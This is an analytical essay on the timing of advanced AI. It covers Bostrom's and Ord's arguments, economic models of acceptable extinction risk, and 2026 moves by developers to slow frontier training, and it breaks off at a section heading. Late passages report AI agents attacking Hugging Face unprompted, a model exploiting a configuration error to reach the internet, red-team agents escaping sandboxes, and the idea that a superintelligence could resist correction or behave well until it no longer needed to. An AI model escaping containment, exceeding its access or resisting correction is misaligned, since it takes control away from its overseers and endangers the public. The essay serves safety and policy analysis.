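In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observes that stars constantly give off energy that nobody uses. A civilization that had spread through space could use it to support a huge number of good lives, so each year of delay wastes a year's worth of energy. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. With lifetimes of about a century, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

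Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about the safety of technological development than its speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

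Bostrom intends the calculation for utilitarians, but he thinks it also holds on many other views, as long as they don't give an extra good life much less weight because there are many others or because it comes later. But if existence cannot benefit anyone, the waste is bad only from an impersonal point of view, as is early extinction. Someone who cares mainly about existing people also has to count those who die during a delay, which gives her a much stronger reason to hurry.

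### Moving the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a more general way to compare speed with safety. He draws a curve whose height at any moment is the value humanity is achieving per year, so the area under it is the value of humanity's whole future. The method works with several theories of what is valuable, provided that you can assign value to particular times and add it up.

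If all kinds of progress came a year sooner, the curve of humanity's value over time would shift a year to the left. Ord calls this an advancement. A delay shifts the curve to the right. Suppose humanity achieves 1 unit of value a year now and will achieve 10 a year at the end of its existence. A one-year advancement skips a year worth 1 unit, and what humanity gets in exchange depends on how it ends.

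If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the Sun burns out, advancing progress by one year replaces a year at the present level with an extra year at the final level. If those years are worth 1 unit and 10 units, the net gain is 9. In general, the gain is about (final value − present value) × years advanced.

Humanity might instead end by inventing something that destroys it. Advancing progress by a year would then bring that end a year closer. Humanity would lose a year at today's level and get nothing in return, so the total value would change by about −(value of a year at today's level) × years advanced. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, which gets you to the best songs sooner but means you hear one fewer.

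| | Progress comes a year sooner | Progress comes a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends on a fixed date | 9 more | 9 less |
| The end moves with progress | 1 less | 1 more |

A gamble on AI combines the two cases. If the transition succeeds, humanity may last until some fixed end, and if it fails, the end comes with the technology. Suppose the chance of success is 90% whether we build AI now or a year later. The delay then loses 9 units if the transition succeeds and adds 1 unit if it fails, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8 units. By this calculation, a delay that doesn't improve safety leaves humanity worse off.

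But 8 units is very little compared with the whole future. The value of survival increases with the length of humanity's future, while the value of an advancement doesn't. If humanity's chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of everything that follows rises by 1.25%. Ord estimates that if humanity lasts a million years, as a typical species does, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as improving our chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

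AI might also speed up all later progress, which would be worth more than a single shift of the curve. A world that never built AI would lose that speedup for good, but building it ten years later would only delay the speedup by ten years.

### Objections to Ord's argument

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that we should act as if humanity's end has a fixed date. A civilization that destroys itself probably does so early, before it can spread into space or become wise, so less value is at stake in its future. Most of the value we can affect would therefore lie in futures with a fixed end, where faster progress helps. Ord's formulas partly support this argument. With the numbers in the table, faster progress is worth having if the chance of a fixed end is above 10%.

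That essay also explains how the bet could go wrong. If self-inflicted ends were 15 times as likely and futures with a fixed end only 10 times as valuable, slowing down would be better. Going faster may also make a self-inflicted end more likely. This is the more serious problem, because the bet assumes that our speed has no effect on which kind of future we get.

In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a supporter of progress objects that Ord gives future value the same weight as present value, though many economists discount it. Ord replies that with discounting, the case for faster progress would rest on impatience, on getting good things sooner even if there are fewer in total. His reply is especially strong for this question, because giving later people's welfare less weight can't show that they gain from haste.

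The same exchange mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that growth can make humanity safer. Faster progress shortens the time we spend at each dangerous stage of technology, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. This is a good reason to hurry through dangers that build up year by year, such as the risk of nuclear war, if a safer period follows. It is less relevant to the danger from the AI transition itself, which humanity has to face once, whether early or late.

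*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) deals mainly with people alive today, but it mentions a simple model by Binder that compares these two kinds of danger. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as, each year, safety work raises the odds of a good transition by a larger proportion than other dangers lower humanity's chance of surviving.

One reader of Ord's essay thought that the effects of almost anything we do now will fade within a few centuries. Ord answered that life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on how far civilization has developed by then, not on the date, so a head start could last. If the reader is right, distant generations lose nothing from a delay, because its effects will have faded too.

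Another reader argued that the suffering of animals on factory farms may outweigh the good in human lives today. If so, the value of the present in Ord's formulas is negative, and skipping a year of it would be an improvement even if humanity also ended a year sooner. People who believe this and expect progress to end factory farming have a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on how humanity ends.

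A further objection, which Ord accepts, is that nobody can advance science, law, institutions and morals all at once. Building AI sooner would advance some technologies a long way, while laws and institutions might hardly move. Ord mentions the astronomer Carl Sagan's worry that our technology is outgrowing our wisdom. Unlike a delay in everything, a delay in AI alone could give the other kinds of progress time to catch up.

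### How much safety a ten-year delay has to buy

We can now work out how much a ten-year delay must reduce the risk to make up for the lost time. Suppose that humanity has a fixed end 10,000 years away, that building AI now has a 90% chance of success, that every year after a success is equally good, and that a catastrophe is worth nothing. To make the case for delay as weak as possible, we'll also count the ten years of waiting as worth nothing, although people would live through them.

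Building now gives an expected 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 good years. Building ten years later, with a chance of success p, gives p × 9,990. The two are equal when p = 9,000 ÷ 9,990, or about 90.09%. The delay therefore increases the expected number of good years if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to below about 9.91%.

The answer depends on how long humanity could last.

| Length of humanity's future after a success now | Chance of success needed after a ten-year delay |
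|---|---|
| 100 years | 100% |
| 160 years | 96% |
| 1,000 years | 90.91% |
| 10,000 years | 90.09% |
| 1 million years | 90.0009% |

In the earlier example with made-up numbers, waiting raised the chance of success from 90% to 96%. A ten-year wait would then be worthwhile if humanity could last more than 160 years. Someone who expects a much shorter future, or who hardly cares what happens after the next century, could reasonably prefer to hurry.

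Nobody can measure the risk from AI to within a tenth of a percentage point, so we can't use this calculation to decide whether a particular delay is worthwhile. If a delay instead raised the risk by a tenth of a point, perhaps because a less careful developer took the lead, the extra risk would do about as much harm as the ten lost years.

### Someone born in 2100

If the transition succeeds in 2040 instead of 2030, only people alive in the 2030s go without its benefits during the ten lost years in this calculation. From 2040 on, life is equally good on both paths.

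As with the dementia cure in the earlier example, someone born in 2100 loses nothing from the delay if AI's medicines, wealth and protection against disasters are in place by then with or without it. If the delay also cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, her chance of growing up after a successful transition would rise from 90% to 91%. Because the delay takes nothing from her, she gains from any fall in risk, however small. If existence cannot benefit her, though, this applies only to the risk that humanity survives in a bad state, not to the risk that it dies out before she is born.

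We can fairly safely assume that the benefits would be in place by 2100. If the transition came in 2040, the delay would make a difference at her birth in 2100 only if the benefits took more than 60 years to reach her. Amodei's prediction for medicine leaves plenty of time for treatments to reach her by then. If a treatment took 65 years to reach her country, perhaps because of long trials and high prices, it would arrive when she was five, instead of five years before her birth on the fast path.

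### Later people who would still lose

Some future people would lose from a delay, most clearly those born during it. If advanced AI arrived in 2040 instead of 2030, a girl born in 2032 would spend her first eight years without its benefits, and if she died of an incurable disease at six, she would never receive them. About 130 million people are born each year, so a ten-year delay would affect more than a billion people born during it.

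Compounding growth could extend the loss much further. Suppose a successful transition raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year and growth then stays at 10%. With a transition in 2030, people in 2100 would consume about 790 times as much as people did in 2030. With a transition in 2040, they would consume about 370 times as much, so the person born in 2100 would be less than half as rich as with the earlier transition.

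How much this matters depends on which of the two earlier utility curves applies. Both are scaled so that a year at the 2030 level of consumption is worth 1.

- On the steeper curve, no amount of wealth can make a year worth more than 2, and by 2100 people are almost there on either path. The delay is worthwhile for them if it raises the chance of success from 90% to 90.06%.
- On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of consumption adds as much as the one before. The delay would have to raise the chance of success to about 99.8%.

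Getting advanced AI sooner could be valuable even to someone born in 2100, if growth stays very fast and extra wealth keeps improving lives. I would not rely on either assumption, but neither is absurd. If Jones and Tonetti are right that some tasks may always need people, growth could eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, and a ten-year delay would then lower that person's income by only about 5%.

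Rapid compounding is hard to believe over much longer periods. Ord notes that if value grew exponentially until the end, moving the curve earlier would make every future moment better by the same proportion. A delay would then reduce the value of the whole future by a fixed share, however long that future lasted. But at 2% a year for 10,000 years, value would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, which is more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ord suggests that growth in proportion to the cube of time might be more realistic for a civilization spreading through space. In that case, a ten-year delay would reduce the value of a 10,000-year future by about 0.4%, and the chance of success would have to rise to about 90.36% to make up for this.

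A delay in reaching space would also put some resources out of reach forever, because the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies away from us. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) examines the limits that physics sets on how much of the universe a civilization could affect. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the share we lose each year is only about one part in five billion. Pablo and Leo suggest a smaller figure, about one part in ten billion, in *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on Bostrom's idea.

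At Ord's rate, we would lose one part in 500 million by waiting ten years. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 90.0000002% would make up for that. We might lose more if other civilizations were also claiming galaxies, but even a loss 1,000 times as large would be only two parts in a million. The number of lives involved could still be astronomical, as Bostrom says, but vastly more would be at stake in a catastrophe.

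Most discoveries that AI made early would benefit distant generations only temporarily, since someone would probably have made them later anyway. Ord makes an exception for saving something irreplaceable. If a species dies out in 2035, or the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, people in 2100 may have lost something that AI could have saved. If a delay became permanent, later generations would also lose the chance to build advanced AI at all.

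Humanity could also suffer an existential catastrophe from another cause while it waited, such as an engineered pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented. Ord thinks natural dangers pose little extinction risk for progress to remove, so human-made dangers matter most here. Suppose these carry a 0.1% risk each year, which a successful transition would end. In the 10,000-year example, a ten-year delay would then have to raise the chance of success to about 91%, rather than the 90.09% needed to make up for the lost years alone. Safety work would have to remove about a tenth of the original danger from AI, which is a much harder target.

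## How much risk the models accept, and whose welfare they count

Someone born in 2100 might lose little or nothing from a ten-year delay in frontier AI, but about 600 million people alive today would die during it if deaths continued at the present rate. Philosophers and economists have built formal models of how much risk from AI is worth taking, and their answers range from almost none to 97%. Much of the disagreement comes from whose welfare they count and how much weight they give to later lives.

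### A threshold of 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die fairly soon without a radical change in medicine.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left. Suppose that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, which gives about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average person's expected life when

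(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold for acceptable risk depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. The threshold also depends on using a baseline in which superintelligence is never built.

The 97% threshold is the point at which a launch stops lengthening the average life, under assumptions that leave out a great deal. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which would include later generations, for future work, so the threshold can't show whether those generations gain from the gamble.

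### How long the living would wait

Bostrom then lets people choose a launch date. Safety research lowers the risk while they wait, but some of them die in the meantime. Let m be the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%, or 1/40), n the rate after a success (0.07%), and r the rate at which the risk falls. Expected life is longest if the launch comes when the risk has dropped to

(m − n) / (m + r).

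Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best time to launch is then after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. If the risk started at 10%, it would already be below 32%, so people who cared only about their own life expectancy should launch at once.

Moderate safety progress can justify a longer wait than either very slow or very fast progress. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 1% a year, no delay would be justified, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. A fall of 10% a year would justify waiting 9.4 years. A fall of 50% a year would justify waiting 3.9 years, because most of the safety work would soon be done.

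People's other preferences also change the answer, though less than you might expect. If people care 3% less about each year than the one before, centuries of extra life appeal to them much less, and the wait in the 50% example grows from 8.8 to about 15 years. If life after a success is also twice as good, they lose more by waiting, and the wait shrinks to just under six years.

People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom models this by assuming that doubling a life makes it only about 67% more valuable. Combined with the other two changes, this assumption lengthens the wait to about nine years, and the launch still goes ahead at a risk of 31%.

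### A short pause at the end

These calculations assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use its abilities in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then much slower gains.

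On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years at that stage. Hurrying beforehand can even make sense, because it brings the most productive period of safety work sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

The best length of pause also depends on what researchers learn. In one version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the first test the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Using the results to decide whether to launch or wait is better than fixing a date in advance.

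Tests this weak can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if a developer ignores the results. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. The argument for hurrying at the start is weaker still, because it relies on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects mainly that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He finds this strange because Bostrom helped to make the far future a moral concern. He thinks the restriction lets Bostrom deny recommending haste, while policymakers could still read Bostrom's paper as an argument for it.

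The criticism is partly fair. The paper's subtitle includes the words "existing people", and the text explains the restriction clearly. But the abstract says that even high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting", and a reader who remembers only that line could easily forget the condition attached to it.

Häggström also argues that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He expects that if they were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would find the question crazy and wouldn't accept even 1%. He adds that the paper ignores whether people consent to the risk.

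Bostrom does consider people's concern for each other. Old people may favour a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may favour an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. But this covers only concern for other living people, not the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

Readers pressed the same point in online discussions of the paper. He answered that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He also said that governments pay little attention to people who might live thousands of years from now. Critics cited rules for storing nuclear waste and limiting climate change as counterexamples. One of them added that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether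 humanity dies out. The critic is right, and the difference matters because even a modest concern for the future could change the best launch date considerably.

Another objection draws on a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, his simplest model would also favour killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this appalling. If you care at all about later generations, a 97% chance of extinction seems even worse than those certain deaths, since the surviving 3% could have descendants.

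He replied that the model shows only average life expectancy, not how unequally people fare. He added that deliberately killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both replies are reasonable, but they also confirm that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to make a risk acceptable.

Some readers thought the paper neglected outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Others wanted estimates of how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait, but he treats them as a variation on the model and doesn't estimate their probability.

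### The best date for humanity

Binder's model, mentioned earlier, applies a similar calculation to humanity as a whole. Humanity first has to survive the wait, and then the launch has to succeed. If the background hazard (the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI) is m, and S(t) is the chance that a launch at time t succeeds, the chance of getting through both is

e^(−mt) × S(t).

The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage gain in S has fallen to m. If the risk from AI falls at rate r, that happens when the risk has dropped to m / (m + r).

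This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula. The main difference is that m now stands for the extinction of humanity instead of the death of an individual. The table applies the two formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, with a made-up background hazard of 0.1% for humanity.

| Whose prospects count | Yearly chance of dying before the launch | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
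|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | 66% | None |
| The average living person, with 40 years left | 2.5% | 32% | 9 years |
| A young person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 23% | 15 years |
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1.9% | 64 years |

The best launch date differs from one living person to another. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more reason to hurry than young and comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. But these differences are much smaller than the gap between the best date for any of them and the best date for humanity as a whole.

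Launching after nine years would give the average living person an expected 774 more years of life and humanity a 68% chance of a successful transition. Launching after 64 years would raise that chance to 92% but cut the average living person's expected remaining life to about 310 years, because most people now alive would be dead by then. The later launch is better for future people, provided that we count it as a loss if they never exist.

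The conflict also exists at lower levels of risk. If launching now carries a 10% risk, a year's delay has to cut that risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for the average living person. A cut of about 0.1 points is enough to offset the background hazard to humanity's chance of a successful transition. If a year of safety work cut the risk by half a point, living people who cared only about themselves would want to launch now, while anyone acting for later generations would want to wait.

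In the 50% example, however, living people could wait 22 years instead of nine if they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations. The risk at launch would then fall from 32% to 16%. If ordinary medical progress doubled the average person's remaining life to 80 years, the best wait for the living alone would also be longer, at about 19 years.

### A planner who counts everyone

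Economists often imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who tries to maximize the welfare of the whole population. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a planner who counts people not yet born as well as the living. His main question is how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for a given gain in wealth.

In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Judging by how much people pay to reduce their risk of death, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. A 1% risk of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the planner uses the AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss would be about 12%, and the planner would stop at once.

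With a 1% annual risk of extinction, how long the planner should continue depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Because life becomes worth more as people get richer, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. On a logarithmic curve, that takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is one in three, and people who survive are 55 times richer. On the steeper curve used earlier, it takes only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%, and survivors are 57% richer.

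Population size makes no difference in this model because everyone shares in both the gain and the danger, so counting future people doesn't automatically make the planner more cautious. But their wealth matters. On the steeper curve, people four times as rich as Americans today would value a year of life at 27 years' consumption and accept a yearly risk of at most about 0.4% for the same 10% growth. If later generations will be that rich anyway, they have less reason than we do to gamble on becoming richer.

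Jones also considers a single risk taken at the start, followed by either 10% growth or immediate infinite consumption. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, the death rate stays the same or halves. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking. Risk aversion measures how steeply the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. It is 1 for the logarithmic curve and higher for steeper curves.

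| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When risk aversion is 2, infinite wealth is worth a risk of only 7%. A year at today's consumption has a value of 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. If the economy otherwise stood still, infinite wealth would therefore justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring later people close to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

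That limit doesn't apply to longer life. In this model, halving the death rate makes the future worth about a third more even if nobody gets richer, which alone would justify a risk of 25%. The risk a planner should accept on behalf of later generations therefore depends more on medicine than on wealth.

### What happens when later people count for more

Jones's planner discounts the future by about 2% a year once births and deaths are included. People living more than a century from now receive about 14% of the total weight. Whether a planner who cared more about them would accept less risk depends on what they would gain from AI.

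With risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, cutting the discount rate to about half a per cent lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality. Later people would have become rich without AI, so the planner would be risking a long future for a temporary advantage. But if AI also halves mortality, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer.

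The 91% figure is hard to take at face value. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives also make the population grow faster forever. Jones gives a simpler example in which the number of births each year stays the same, and doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both examples assume that people would never live that long without AI. If ordinary medicine would eventually extend lives as much, the acceptable risk would be much lower.

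He compares using AI with never using it, and says waiting might be better if the risk can still fall. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, his figures are too high.

### A much more cautious planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion. They imagine AI that does all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions. The economy grows at perhaps 30% a year instead of 1.75% if the AI's aims match human interests, and everyone dies if they don't.

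The second column of the table gives the largest risk of immediate extinction that their planner accepts at a 3% discount rate. The third gives the result of the same calculation if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes.

| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's result | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

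Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, so they conclude that the planner should reject AI unless it is almost perfectly safe. (Their text gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, which doesn't match their results.) By contrast, the logarithmic planner accepts nearly an even chance of extinction.

Most of the gap between them and Jones comes from how they value being alive. With Jones's value of life, the two models give largely similar results. They measure consumption as a multiple of the least a person can survive on, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At American levels of consumption, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. With risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption. Nobody could live on a dollar a year, so their most cautious figures aren't a good guide to how much risk to accept.

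Growiec and Prettner also ask how far off extinction would have to be for the planner to accept it as a certainty. With 30% growth, risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, it would have to be about 196 years away. A planner can include all future people in principle and still give most of them almost no weight. At that discount rate, everyone who might live after the 196th year together gets about 0.28% of the total weight, so their loss counts the same as a 0.28% risk of extinction now.

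Extinction could also become more likely as the economy grows. In one version of their model, the yearly risk rises with consumption towards an upper limit. With the same settings, the planner accepts a limit of only about 0.009% a year, compared with 1.7% on the logarithmic curve. This danger would fall mainly on later generations, and models with a single risk at the start omit it.

### Paying for safety

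The interests of living and later people conflict mostly over timing. Both groups gain if developers can reduce the risk without delaying AI. In Bostrom's simplest model, each percentage point of risk removed in this way adds 14 years to the average living person's expected life.

Jones puts the value of a typical 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years' consumption. In a 2025 paper, he argued that spending to reduce the risk from AI is justified even if we give future generations no weight. How much to spend depends on whether the money would lower the risk, which is much harder to estimate than the value of a life. Growiec and Prettner likewise conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and this holds even without their most extreme figures.

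### The models compared

The verdicts in the first, third and fourth rows of this table compare having AI with never having it, while those in the other two rows compare launch dates.

| Model | People counted | Discounting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | Alive today | None | A launch lengthens the average life at any risk below 97% |
| Bostrom, choice of date | Alive today | None to 5% a year | Launch at once or after a few years in most cases, often with a short pause once the system exists |
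| Jones, one-off risk with 10% growth | Living and future people | About 2% a year, including births and deaths | With risk aversion of 2 or 3, accept 2–5%, or 27–29% if mortality halves |
| Growiec and Prettner, immediate extinction or 30% growth | Living and future people | 0.2–5% a year (3% for the figures here) | Accept 45% on the logarithmic curve, but at most 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5 or more |
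| Binder | Humanity as a whole | None | Wait until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success falls to the background hazard |

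## Whether slower development would bring the same benefits at lower risk

Bostrom admits that the models used to recommend a waiting time assume somebody can choose when advanced AI arrives. Nobody fully controls that date, and a clumsy attempt to delay it could leave everyone worse off. In the opening example, waiting lowered the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4% and raised the expected value for later people from 90 to 96. A real delay would have a similar effect only if five premises hold. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and they fit fairly naturally under these premises.

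| Premise | What could go wrong, from Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| 1. Delay is achievable | A pause comes too early, seems pointless and puts people off a later one. Warnings go unheeded, nothing bad happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility. Some campaigners turn violent and sensible policy becomes impossible. |
| 2. The time gained makes AI safer | Bad rules produce paperwork instead of safety. AI companies close ranks, and safety researchers lose money and influence. |
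| 3. Less careful developers don't take the lead | Work moves abroad or underground. An exemption for national security shifts it to the military. Governments start to see AI as a strategic prize. Countries cheat on a treaty, or accuse each other of cheating. |
| 4. Other dangers don't cancel the gain | Dangers that better AI could have reduced last longer. A recession makes people more hostile to each other. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. |
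| 5. The benefits still arrive | A temporary pause becomes permanent. The authority that enforces it becomes totalitarian. |

If either of the first two premises is false, later people mostly end up where they would have been, with an expected value of about 90. If one of the other three is false, they could end up well below that. So trying to slow down can be justified despite a lot of doubt about whether it will work, but only with much less doubt about whether it will backfire.

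### A ban or a speed limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case for stopping development entirely in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can reliably choose what goals a system ends up with. In their view, researchers can correct a weak system that has the wrong goals, but a superintelligence could stop them from correcting it, so they would have to get its goals right on the first try.

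Bostrom summarizes their remedy as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date. Yet they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

If they are right about the danger, most of the ways a pause could backfire no longer matter. In the opening example, building now at a 95% risk of catastrophe is worth 5, which is less than the 10 for a world that never builds advanced AI, so even a permanent ban would be an improvement.

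Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for far less. He says pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators check that they have, and that it doesn't require halting training.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

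In November he followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would limit the speed of frontier developers through a waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers could not use a much more capable new model to help develop the next frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

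A 90-day wait for each generation of models could add up to the extra year he wants. That would take four generations if nothing useful happened during the waits. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working.

### What slowing down meant in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. It says the world lacks these tools, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it but added that he would like the companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

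Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span on September 12. A few days later, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that any of them could in theory slow down at any time. Competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

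OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models soon afterwards, but for a more immediate reason. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents could escape, move between systems and reach the live internet by using unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on October 1.

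Anthropic's delay is longer and didn't follow an incident. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the time.

- Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them.
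- The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, to make them harder to steal.
- It has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is replacing outside software with its own.

Anthropic also bars each new model from research on its successors for 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will recover some of the lost time. But he says the company will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January. Anthropic announced these steps eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a delay.

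But a six-week pause at one company does not delay AI development worldwide by six weeks. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if every developer had stopped for six weeks, that would be about a ninth of the shorter delay that Amodei hopes for.

A longer delay would probably need laws, and by early December there were none. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was no real enforcement, only a voluntary agreement the companies signed at the White House. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can afford the fixed costs of the rules and small ones can't.

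That objection is weaker than it sounds, since Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies. But the law would not cover smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which also worry safety researchers.

A ban lasting decades would need much wider support. Some philosophers have suggested using AI accidents as warning shots to build that support. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt this would work. Companies can describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, a large one might come too late, and the most dangerous systems might behave well until they no longer needed to. It is also hard to defend letting people be seriously harmed for the sake of a ban that may never happen.

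Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about lost jobs. If automation came quickly, workers in many countries might see a common threat and demand a freeze on frontier research, whereas slow automation would let governments calm them with small concessions. The plan might therefore mean supporting faster automation for a while. This is an odd bargain for later generations, because it speeds AI up now in the hope of stopping it later, and the backlash might fail to stop it. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments and a higher risk of war.

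The first premise is therefore true of short delays by single companies, but nobody has yet shown that all frontier AI developers can slow down by a year.

### What researchers could do with the time

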